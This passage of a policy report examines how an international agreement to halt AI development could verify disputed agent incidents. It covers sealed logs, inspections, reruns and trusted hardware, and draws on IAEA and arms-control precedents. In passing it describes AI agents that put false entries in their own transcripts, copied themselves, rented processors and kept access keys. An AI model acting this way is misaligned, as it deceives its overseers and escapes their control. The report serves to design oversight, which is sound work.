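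OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency directly. A halt agreement would more likely send the report through the host state, which could change it. State A could classify much of the file as a military secret, or wait for its own experts to settle on a benign explanation before telling anyone. It would be better for the laboratory to send the same report to its government and the technical body at the same time, so that the government could comment on it but not rewrite it.

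Governments that dislike international oversight may well refuse that. They might accept a short first notice with fixed contents: the time of the incident, the model involved, the outside systems it touched, and a list of the records the laboratory holds. The notice would reveal little and make it harder for State A to claim later that a record never existed.

### Preserving the records

OpenAI could discover a June incident in August because it still had its records from June. A laboratory that deleted its logs after thirty days to save money on storage would have had nothing to review. An agreement would need to set a minimum period for keeping agents' logs. It would also need a preservation order that covers everything and takes effect with the first notice.

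That order has to cover more than the transcript. Investigators would also want the task instructions, the permissions in force that day, the network records, any scoring program, and the model itself. A laboratory that takes a dangerous model out of service should keep an encrypted copy and the means to decrypt it.

The complaining state can lose evidence too, often by following ordinary good practice. Services Australia closed the portal, began fixing the code and considered retiring the system. Repairs like these change the machine where the agent left traces, so someone needs to make an exact copy of the disk first. Otherwise State A can fairly object that nobody can check what was on State B's server.

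### Access under the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, is the most detailed proposal for giving outsiders access. It contains a draft treaty overseen by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit large training runs immediately, so its inspectors would look for hidden training rather than reconstruct what an agent had done, but much of the inspection system could serve both purposes.

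Article VII would cover data centres that states have declared. It provides for continuous checks by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Operators would declare what their chips were computing, and the technical body could repeat some of that work to test the declaration. If it lacked enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. Military and other sensitive sites could have lighter physical access and more automated checks. Probably no government would sign without this exception, but it also gives a host state a reason to call a site sensitive.

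Article X covers suspicions that these routine checks do not resolve. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours to inspectors approved by both sides, but would not have to accept more than 20 of these challenge inspections a year. The article also protects whistleblowers and allows the United States and China to verify compliance independently, so that neither has to rely on the technical body alone.

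Nobody could clear thousands of chips out of a hidden data centre within a 24-hour access deadline without being noticed, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. In a dispute over an agent's behaviour, rapid access would therefore help only if the preservation rules had already protected the logs. Approving the inspectors could also use up the 24 hours, unless the parties had agreed on a list of names beforehand.

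The annual limit protects states from harassment and from spying disguised as inspection. It works better for suspicious buildings, which should be rare, than for incidents involving agents, which are common. In AISI's exercise alone, agents acted against real outsiders in ten runs. Under a conditional halt, the technical body would have to settle most complaints from documents and save its inspections for cases where documents conflict or are missing.

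The drafters cite START I, the nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, as a more useful precedent for sharing the documents themselves. Each side had to give the other almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and formatting details needed to interpret it. State B would likewise want raw machine records from State A's laboratory and the means to read them. But an agent's log may contain customers' files and the laboratory's research, while a missile's flight data reveals little beyond the missile itself.

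Whistleblowers matter because inspectors can ask only for records they know about, and an engineer may be the only person able to tell them that a folder is missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and noted their strong precedent. But State A may regard an engineer as a spy for talking to a body that includes its rival. A treaty can forbid retaliation, but while the engineer lives in State A, their protection depends on State A keeping that promise. Offering asylum elsewhere would make the promise more credible.

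### Trusting a rival's records

Once State A has handed over a log, State B will want to know that nobody has edited it. The best-established tool for this is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match the first one's. To seal a log, the laboratory computes a new fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

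*hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)*

Here *eₙ* is the latest entry, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint and *H* is the hash function. Anyone who alters entry 40 changes the fortieth fingerprint and every one after it. If the laboratory sends its latest fingerprint to the technical body every minute, it cannot rewrite anything older than a minute without being detected. The technical body learns almost nothing about the contents until there is a dispute.

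In a variant of this method, the laboratory arranges the fingerprints in a branching tree so that it can disclose only part of the log. It can reveal one entry out of a million and prove that the entry belonged to the sealed log by supplying about twenty other fingerprints. State A could then release the entries about the rented processors and keep its research private. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to help detect fraudulent website certificates, and laboratories could adopt the method now.

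Sealing proves only that an entry has not changed since it was written. A seal would have preserved the false entries that some of OpenAI's agents put in their transcripts. A dishonest laboratory could also write false entries as it went along, or leave one machine out of the log. It would be safer for equipment the agent cannot access to write the log, and for the technical body to compare it with the payment company's records and those of State B's server. State A would find it hard to forge a log that matched records it did not control.

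A rerun could catch some of the remaining forgeries. Scher and Thiergart describe a verifier repeating part of the computation that an operator says its chips performed, in a data centre both sides trust not to leak it. They proposed this for checking the size of training runs. To check an agent's log, the verifier would give the model exactly the logged inputs and see whether it produces the recorded text. The verifier would not change any instructions, because this rerun would test only whether the transcript is genuine.

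Models usually generate text partly at random, and chips can differ slightly in how they round numbers, so the laboratory would have to record the random choices and the verifier would have to tolerate small mismatches. Setting up a facility that both sides trust would be harder. State A would be sending its most valuable model there, and Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

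State A might prefer a test that gives State B an answer without revealing the weights, the numbers that make up the model. The test could run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can be set to run only code both sides have approved and to release only the agreed result. State B might learn, for example, how often the model rents processors when given a clear spending limit. A hash of the weights, taken when the agent was running, would show whether State A had submitted the same model. NVIDIA already sells chips with trusted execution environments, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and State A would have the chips in its own building.

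| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-sealed logs | Nobody changed an entry after it was written | In use in other fields |
| Cameras, seals and resident inspectors | Nobody moved or opened the equipment unseen | Routine in nuclear inspections |
| Reruns in a neutral facility | The model really produced the recorded text | Research, and the facility would have to be built |
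| Tests in a trusted execution environment | How the model behaves, without its weights | On sale, but doubtful against a state |
| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | What the chip was computing | Research |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips. But they warned that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. A year later, Scher and colleagues considered current remote monitoring too easy for chip owners to bypass, and proposed keeping inspectors on site or the chips switched off until the technology matured. People with physical access can often make up for missing technology, but relying on them makes the agreement more intrusive and so harder to sign.

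### Secret evidence

Much of what a complaining state knows may come from spies, intercepted messages or hacking the laboratory's network. Suppose State B has intercepted a message in which State A's engineers admit that the agent copied itself. If State B discloses the message, State A can work out which channel is insecure and close it, or arrest whoever passed the message on. But State A cannot respond to a message it hasn't seen, whether by explaining that the engineers were joking or discussing another run, or by showing that the message is forged. The IAEA has faced the same problem with an intelligence file on Iran.

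The host state may also have legitimate reasons to withhold part of a file, such as protecting model weights, customers' data or military contracts, but it could also use those reasons to hide embarrassing evidence. The planned American–Chinese incident channel would carry only notices, yet Triolo told VOA that its durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

One compromise is to show the intelligence to the technical body alone and give State A a summary, but a summary detailed enough for State A to answer could often reveal the source. In some national security cases, British courts use a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material on behalf of the person it concerns but generally may not discuss it with that person afterwards. Such a lawyer could spot a contradiction in State B's file but, without talking to the laboratory's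 engineers, would struggle to say whether a log entry meant what State B claimed.

Intelligence is better used as a tip. State B tells the technical body where to look, inspectors go there, and the finding relies on what they collect themselves. Article X suits this approach, particularly if the inspectors also visit sites that nobody has mentioned, so that State A cannot easily tell which visit came from a tip. But the extra visits would count towards the annual limit of 20. State B could also deposit a hash of its secret file on the day it complains. This would prove that State B had not changed the file after hearing State A's answer, though not that the file was true.

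Tips fail when the host state has already destroyed the evidence or refuses access to it. The technical body then has only the secret file, and whether it may count the missing evidence against State A depends on the burden of proof. The secret file alone should not be enough for a finding. A finding would stop training in every party to the agreement, and most of them would have to take State B's word for evidence they had never seen and State A had never had a chance to answer.

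## How the International Atomic Energy Agency turns anomalies into findings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent half a century dealing with states that may be hiding something. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the agency uses checks called safeguards to verify that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 sites and drew conclusions about 179 states, according to figures from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Few of these checks have ended in a formal finding, and those few are the closest thing drafters have to case law for a disputed AI incident.

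### From a declaration to the Security Council

A case passes through seven steps.

1. Declaration: the state lists its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves.
2. Inspection: inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and check the agency's seals and cameras. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because uranium particles can stay in a building for years after the equipment has gone.
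3. Anomaly: something doesn't match. A quantity is short, or uranium turns up where the state declared none.
4. Request for explanation: the agency asks the state to account for the anomaly and judges whether the answer is technically credible. It may ask for documents, samples or access to another site.
5. Report: if the answers settle nothing, the Director General (at present Grossi) reports to the Board of Governors.
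6. Vote: the Board decides what the facts amount to. It has 35 member states and generally meets five times a year, according to NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). A simple majority of those voting is enough, and nobody has a veto.
7. Referral: the Board reports the case to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members do have a veto.

Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In March 1995 the Board confirmed that inspectors should verify the "correctness and completeness" of declarations (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if everything in it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it.

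States benefit from satisfying the inspectors. If the agency is confident that a state has no hidden plant for extracting plutonium, it can cut its visits to an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

A case can repeat the middle steps for years. In June 2022 the Board urged Iran to accept Grossi's offer of further talks about unexplained uranium. In November he reported no progress, and the Board declared it "essential and urgent" that Iran act (IAEA, 2023). That phrase comes from paragraph 18 of the agency's model agreement, which lets the Board demand immediate action even while the state is disputing the matter elsewhere.

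### Paragraph 19

The Board can act on either of two grounds. Under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute, it can find a state in non-compliance, meaning it has broken its safeguards obligations, for example by failing to declare material. Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model agreement that specialists call INFCIRC/153, the Board may report a state if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

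To make a finding, the agency doesn't have to prove that a state diverted anything, only that it can't rule diversion out. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, pointed out that "diversion" is not a technical term. It roughly means taking nuclear material out of declared peaceful use. The model agreement says safeguards aim to detect material that has gone to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a problem without knowing why the material went missing. If an AI trigger similarly covered access that an agent obtained for purposes unknown, the adjudicator could avoid much of the argument about motive.

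The model agreement also gives the state some protection. Before acting under paragraph 19, the Board must consider how much assurance the inspections did provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state can ask the Board to consider a disputed question and can take part in the discussion, but it cannot appeal. The agreement sends most other disputes to three arbitrators but expressly excludes findings under paragraph 19, so the Board, a political body, makes the final decision.

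Paragraph 19 does not require the Board to ask *why* the agency cannot verify. A state may have locked the inspectors out, or someone else may have bombed the building. This gap mattered little for decades but is now at the centre of the dispute over Iran.

### Significant quantities and false alarms

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is the basis for the figure of ten possible weapons in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

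In 1977, an advisory group proposed numbers for the significant quantity, the detection time and the two error probabilities, according to NPEC, an American research centre on nuclear policy. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as a test of guilt, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

To apply them, inspectors draw up a balance for each part of a plant:

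*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

The difference between recorded and measured nuclear material is seldom exactly zero, because every scale and chemical assay has some error. Inspectors therefore set a threshold above which a shortfall triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more thefts but also causes more false alarms. Typical goals are a false-alarm probability of no more than 5% and a detection probability of 90%.

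If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, a 5% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at 1.645σ. For the measured loss to exceed that threshold 90% of the time, the real loss must be 1.282σ above it, or about 2.93σ. Detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium therefore requires a σ of about 2.7 kg or less. A plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with an overall error of 1% has a σ of 80 kg, so the smallest annual loss it could reliably detect is about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities. This is why inspectors also use cameras and seals, and draw up balances more than once a year.

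At a 5% rate, a hundred honest accounts would produce about five false alarms. These do little harm, because an alarm only leads to questions. No one has a figure for the probability that the Board wrongly condemns a state, which is not the same as the 5%.

### What has no counterpart in an AI incident

Nuclear accounting works because plutonium cannot be in two places at once. If an agent copies itself to a server abroad, the original file stays where it was, so the laboratory's inventory shows no loss. Money and processor time behave more like plutonium. In the hypothetical case, the technical body could compare the processor hours the agent rented with the hours its research used, and any difference would be an anomaly. It could not do the same for an access key, because using a key does not use it up.

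Power also has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity". The 8 kg figure for plutonium is based on bomb physics, but nobody knows how many processors or passwords would let an agent escape control. Drafters could pick a number, which might be useful as a threshold for inquiry, but it would have much less scientific support.

No one could calculate a comparable false-alarm rate for a test of power-seeking. Inspectors can calibrate a scale with a known weight. Calibrating such a test would require a set of agents that everyone accepts do not seek power, and laboratories have none, despite their records of vast numbers of agent runs.

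Nuclear material moves because people move it, so a shortage that isn't an error can usually be traced to someone under the state's authority. An AI agent, however, can act without being told to, so proof that it took the processors would still leave the adjudicator with several of the explanations from the hypothetical case.

### North Korea, South Korea and Egypt

In its first declaration to the agency, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors could check this because one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The inspectors' samples indicated several separations over several years.

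The agency wanted to look at two sites that seemed to hold the missing waste. North Korea said they were military and refused access. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond the declared sites. The agency had never used that power in a case of suspected undeclared material, according to *Personal Reflections*, a collection of essays by people who had worked with the agency. In March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board reported the country to the Security Council, with Russia in favour and China against.

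The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production but put off the question of what it had done before. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency did excellent technical work and was probably right about the plutonium, but that gave it no way to keep North Korea in the treaty.

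In 2004 South Korea told the agency that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 and separated plutonium in the early 1980s. It had not declared the work, which yielded less than a gram of each material. Early in 2005 the agency reported that Egypt had also failed to declare some nuclear material and experiments. Both governments cooperated, and the Board expressed concern about South Korea but made no formal finding of non-compliance against either country.

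Goldschmidt (2009), who ran the agency's safeguards department during both cases, questioned this in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. He asked whether the two states had been in non-compliance and, if so, why the Board had not reported them. He wanted the Board to clarify the record so that it would treat later cases consistently. Likewise, if a cooperative AI laboratory's incident never gets a formal label, nobody can tell later whether the adjudicator thought the trigger had not been met or preferred not to say.

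### Iran from 2003 to 2006, and Syria

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a hidden enrichment plant at Natanz. By November 2003 inspectors had documented years of undeclared work with uranium and plutonium. The agency's Board deplored this work but did not call it non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, accept more intrusive inspections and resolve the outstanding issues, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Addressing Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2003). A referral to the UN Security Council could have wrecked that deal.

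The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium. In September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and in February 2006 it reported the country to the Security Council. The finding followed a change in the diplomacy rather than new evidence, as it relied on failures set out almost two years earlier in the report of November 2003.

The Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions when Iran did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

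In 2005 the United States also showed the agency secret documents, reportedly from a laptop from Iran, about explosives tests and a missile warhead. Iran called them forgeries and complained, with some justice, that it could not answer documents it had not been allowed to keep or, in some cases, see. The agency asked the states that had supplied the material for permission to share more, but they were slow to agree. In 2015 the agency concluded from these documents and other evidence that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb before the end of 2003. The Board had not needed the documents to find Iran in non-compliance in 2005, because Iran's undeclared nuclear material was enough.

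Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor in Syria in 2007, and Syria cleared the ruins. Inspectors were allowed one visit, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles had come from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought improbable, and refused inspectors further access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor. Its Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against. The Council took no action. In 2024, while the Assad government was still in power, inspectors took samples at three other sites said to be connected with the building and found particles of processed uranium at one.

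### Iran since June 2025

The later case against Iran also began with particles. From 2019 onwards, inspectors asked Iran about man-made uranium found at places it had never declared. Grossi concluded in May 2025 that Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities at three sites, which were part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018, and nobody outside Iran knows where it was moved.

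On 12 June 2025 the Board used both of its grounds in a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). It found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites was non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It left the referral for later. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025).

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian translation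 of Grossi's latest report, gives this chronology.

Meanwhile Britain, France and Germany had brought back the UN sanctions on Iran that were lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. They used a mechanism called snapback, under which the sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. The sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, but Russia and China denied that the procedure was valid, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. A year later the committee meant to oversee them had still not met, Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported. A halt agreement could copy the snapback rule to prevent a veto, but a powerful state could still refuse to carry out the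 result.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to repeat both findings in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 9 September it finally reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. When the Council met on 27 October, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda.

By 13 November inspectors still could not say where the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels were, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude" that there had been no diversion. Tabnak pointed out that this does not prove Iran diverted anything.

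Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". The Western powers replied that no technical or safety reason now kept inspectors out. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they added that Iran had not given the agency the precise location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had also kept inspectors out of sites that had not been bombed, except the power station at Bushehr.

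Fear of being bombed again might explain Iran's refusal to provide a written inventory, because an inventory with locations is also a list of targets. Danger to inspectors cannot explain it. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. In November it objected to an American reward of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying the money might tempt inspectors to spy. In the agency's view, none of this releases Iran from its obligations. But a state with nothing to hide might have behaved in much the same way, so the refusal is weaker evidence of concealment than it would be in peacetime.

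In a joint statement that month, Iran, China and Russia said full inspections would require an end to attacks and "credible assurances" against new ones, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. A government could make a similar argument about its AI laboratory's logs if it thought a rival would use them to find weaknesses in the laboratory's systems.

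### Whether findings follow alliances

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Najafi called the September resolution a "political tool" that had destroyed confidence in the agency's impartiality. At the Security Council in October, Iran's envoy said an "established double standard" shielded the aggressor and criticised the victim (NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*). Iran, Russia and China had already argued in September that the finding of June 2025 was politically motivated and baseless and had paved the way for the attacks, according to Al-Ahed News' *إيران وروسيا والصين* (2026).

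The last of these claims is partly right. Israel cannot have planned its campaign in the one day between the vote and the attack, so the finding did not directly cause it. But the finding gave the attackers a justification to cite, and the next state in Iran's position will remember that the attack followed the finding.

In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, the sponsors answered that the Statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance and that their "technical and balanced" resolution merely completed this step. This is less convincing because the Board had put the step off at five meetings over 15 months, as the same statement recounts. The Board evidently accepts that it must report but chooses when, and that choice is political.

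Grossi defends himself mostly by how he writes. He reports what inspectors could not see and leaves the consequences to the Board. Iran, Russia and China used this in their favour in June 2026, pointing out that he had not recommended any punitive action (Mehr News Agency's *Iran, Russia, and China issue joint statement at IAEA*). He has also repeatedly told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he works for the attackers. Iran would have liked him to condemn the United States and Israel outright.

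The older cases are a better test than the speeches. The table also includes Libya, which admitted to a secret weapons programme in December 2003 and gave it up.

| Case | Relations with Washington | Cooperation with inspectors | Board's decision | First suspicion to referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Hostile | Refused a special inspection | Non-compliance, reported | Under a year |
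| Libya, 2003–04 | Hostile, but improving | Full, after it confessed | Non-compliance, reported for information only | Three months |
| South Korea, 2004 | Ally | Good | No formal finding | No referral |
| Egypt, 2005 | Partner | Good | No formal finding | No referral |
| Iran, 2002–06 | Hostile | Partial | Non-compliance, reported | Three and a half years |
| Syria, 2008–11 | Hostile | One visit, then refusal | Non-compliance, reported | Three years |
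| Iran, 2019–26 | Hostile | Poor, then almost none | Non-compliance, reported | Seven years |

Every state that the Board reported was on bad terms with the United States, or had been until recently, and neither of the states it spared was, which fits the charge. However, every reported state except Libya had also obstructed inspectors, so differences in cooperation explain the pattern nearly as well. Libya's case is harder for the Board's defenders to explain, because Libya cooperated and the Board still gave it the label that it withheld from South Korea later the same year. But Libya had bought equipment and designs for a bomb, while South Korea's scientists had made only tiny amounts of nuclear material.

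A case in which an American ally locked inspectors out would settle whether the alliance theory is right, but this record contains none. The closest test from the other side came in February 2006, when Russia and China voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council despite having good relations with it. Their votes since then fit the theory much better.

The votes of less committed states are also informative. Most of the thirteen cosponsors of the September 2026 resolution are American allies, so their support is weak evidence. The Board's membership did not change between June and September, yet the majority grew from 21 to 23 and abstentions fell from ten to eight. Two governments that had abstained in June were apparently willing to report Iran after three more months without inspections.

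The strongest charge of bias concerns who undergoes full inspection. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France accept safeguards only at selected facilities, and the agency's annual conclusions about them cover only those facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the NPT and have their own limited agreements. The agency has therefore never had to make a finding of this kind against a great power. Under a halt agreement, the host state would usually be the United States or China, because most frontier laboratories are there. The IAEA's record gives no direct evidence of how either would respond to such a finding.

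### What an AI agreement could borrow

The separation between the technical report and the political vote is worth copying. In 2003 politics delayed a finding against Iran but did not alter the inspectors' report, and the Board could still use that report two years later. If the inspectors had also decided whether to refer Iran, the European governments would have had a strong reason to press them for a softer account of the facts. In the hypothetical case, the technical body would report what the rented processors ran, whether anyone used the key after the task ended, and which records it had not received. The political body would then decide whether those findings met the trigger.

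The Board's pace would be much less useful. Its quickest contested case took nearly a year, during which an AI laboratory may release several new models. A halt agreement would need fixed dates for the report and the vote, so that a majority could not keep postponing an awkward case.

Drafters could also borrow the idea that non-cooperation is itself a ground for action. Otherwise, a host state that expects the evidence to count against it does best to withhold that evidence. Under a rule like paragraph 19, the political body could act because State A had refused to hand over the logs, without claiming to know that the agent sought power.

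The rule would need two changes, however. When the Board acts under paragraph 19, the consequences fall on the state that the agency could not verify. A worldwide halt would fall on everyone, so a state losing the AI race could stop its rivals by refusing to cooperate over its own incident. The consequences of a refusal should therefore fall first on the host state's laboratories. The political body should also have to ask who made verification impossible. If State B had broken into State A's network and destroyed the logs, State B should not be able to cite the missing logs as grounds for a halt.

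## How rival states have disputed compliance with other arms-control treaties

Most arms-control treaties have nothing like the IAEA's inspectors or its Board. When one party accuses another, the two governments argue between themselves or take the matter to a meeting of all the parties. In most of the disputes below, everyone agreed that an event such as an epidemic or a tremor had happened, but disagreed about its cause or purpose. State A and State B similarly agree that there was an AI incident but disagree about whether it was power-seeking.

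### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A powerful radar deep inside a country could help guide such a defence, so the treaty let each side build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. In 1983 the Americans spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It filled two ten-storey buildings and stood almost 3,000 miles from the north-eastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

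Moscow did not deny that the radar existed, but said it would track objects in space. The rule about location did not apply to space-tracking radars, so the dispute was about the radar's purpose.

The radar's antenna faced inwards, across Soviet territory, to cover the north-eastern approach for missiles. Its direction was good evidence of the radar's purpose, and Soviet officials knew it. In an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has put online, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. He also recorded that Moscow had told the Americans many times that it was for tracking objects in space. Soviet files could have settled the case almost three years before the Soviet government did.

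The Soviet government made concessions slowly. In 1987 it let American visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk radar site. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* suggested that this might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. The Soviets also answered complaints with countercharges about a planned American radar at Fylingdales Moor in England. They offered to turn the Krasnoyarsk station over to international use and later gave it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Washington rejected these compromises and demanded that the radar be dismantled. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported one ambassador's view that the quarrel had become largely a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give.

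Both governments were looking for a way to settle the dispute. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar and salvage part of their investment, while the two sides issued a joint statement on the treaty. A Soviet paper, also held at George Washington University, listed dismantling the equipment as a last resort, on condition that neither side left the treaty for ten years.

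In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told his American counterpart that the station was an early-warning radar, and that its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station was "an open violation", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to reduce strategic weapons, and the radar was an obstacle, as Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog, recounted. No new evidence had forced the admission. Shevardnadze also told parliament that dismantling the station gave Moscow the right to insist on a clear answer about American radars in Greenland and England (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

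Loss of face should matter less when a host state admits that an incident triggers the halt than when it admits breaking a treaty, but halting its own training would be a far greater loss than giving up one badly placed radar.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States raised Krasnoyarsk in the Standing Consultative Commission for more than five years, according to a U.S. government statement (1988). The ABM Treaty had created the commission to consider questions about compliance and situations that either side found ambiguous. Delegations from the two governments met in private and could exchange information voluntarily and agree on how to dismantle equipment. But the commission had no inspectors and no neutral members, so it could reach a conclusion only if the accused state accepted it.

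The ABM Treaty's Standing Consultative Commission was good at clarifying vague terms. During the treaty's first fifteen years, most American complaints concerned ambiguous parts of the text, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). The two sides dealt with these by writing agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode". A similar commission could do useful work under a halt agreement before any incident occurs, when neither state yet knows which interpretation would suit it. It could decide, for instance, whether an agent exceeds its permissions by keeping an access key after its task ends if nobody told it to delete the key.

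Krasnoyarsk was a harder problem because the rule was clear and the Soviet Union was lying. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," said Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. "The problem is violations." He was right about the commission's limits, but his own administration had weakened it. Everard found in *Arms Control Discourse* that Washington heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks there harder.

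The Soviet paper on dismantling the radar advised against discussing other American complaints at the coming summit because the commission could deal with them, even though the commission could not decide anything. A government could use the planned American–Chinese incident channel in the same way, by pointing to continuing talks there whenever anyone asked for an answer.

### The 9M729 missile

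The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. FAS's *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) quotes the State Department's July 2014 announcement that Russia was breaking its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a cruise missile of this kind. Barnes reports in *Russia, U.S. Face Off Over INF Treaty* that American officials believed the tests had begun as early as 2008.

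Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2014) noted that the United States had accused Russia of a violation without giving details or naming the missile, so outside experts had to guess which one it meant. Russia used this lack of detail in its defence. According to Woolf (2014), of the Congressional Research Service, Russia complained after a meeting in Moscow in September 2014 that the Americans had offered no details and had not addressed its concerns about their own compliance.

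A White House official first publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in November 2017, RFE/RL (2017) reported. Russia then had a specific allegation to answer, and said the missile's range was within the treaty's limit. Experts feared that inspectors might be unable to distinguish the 9M729 by sight from the Iskander-M, which the treaty allowed.

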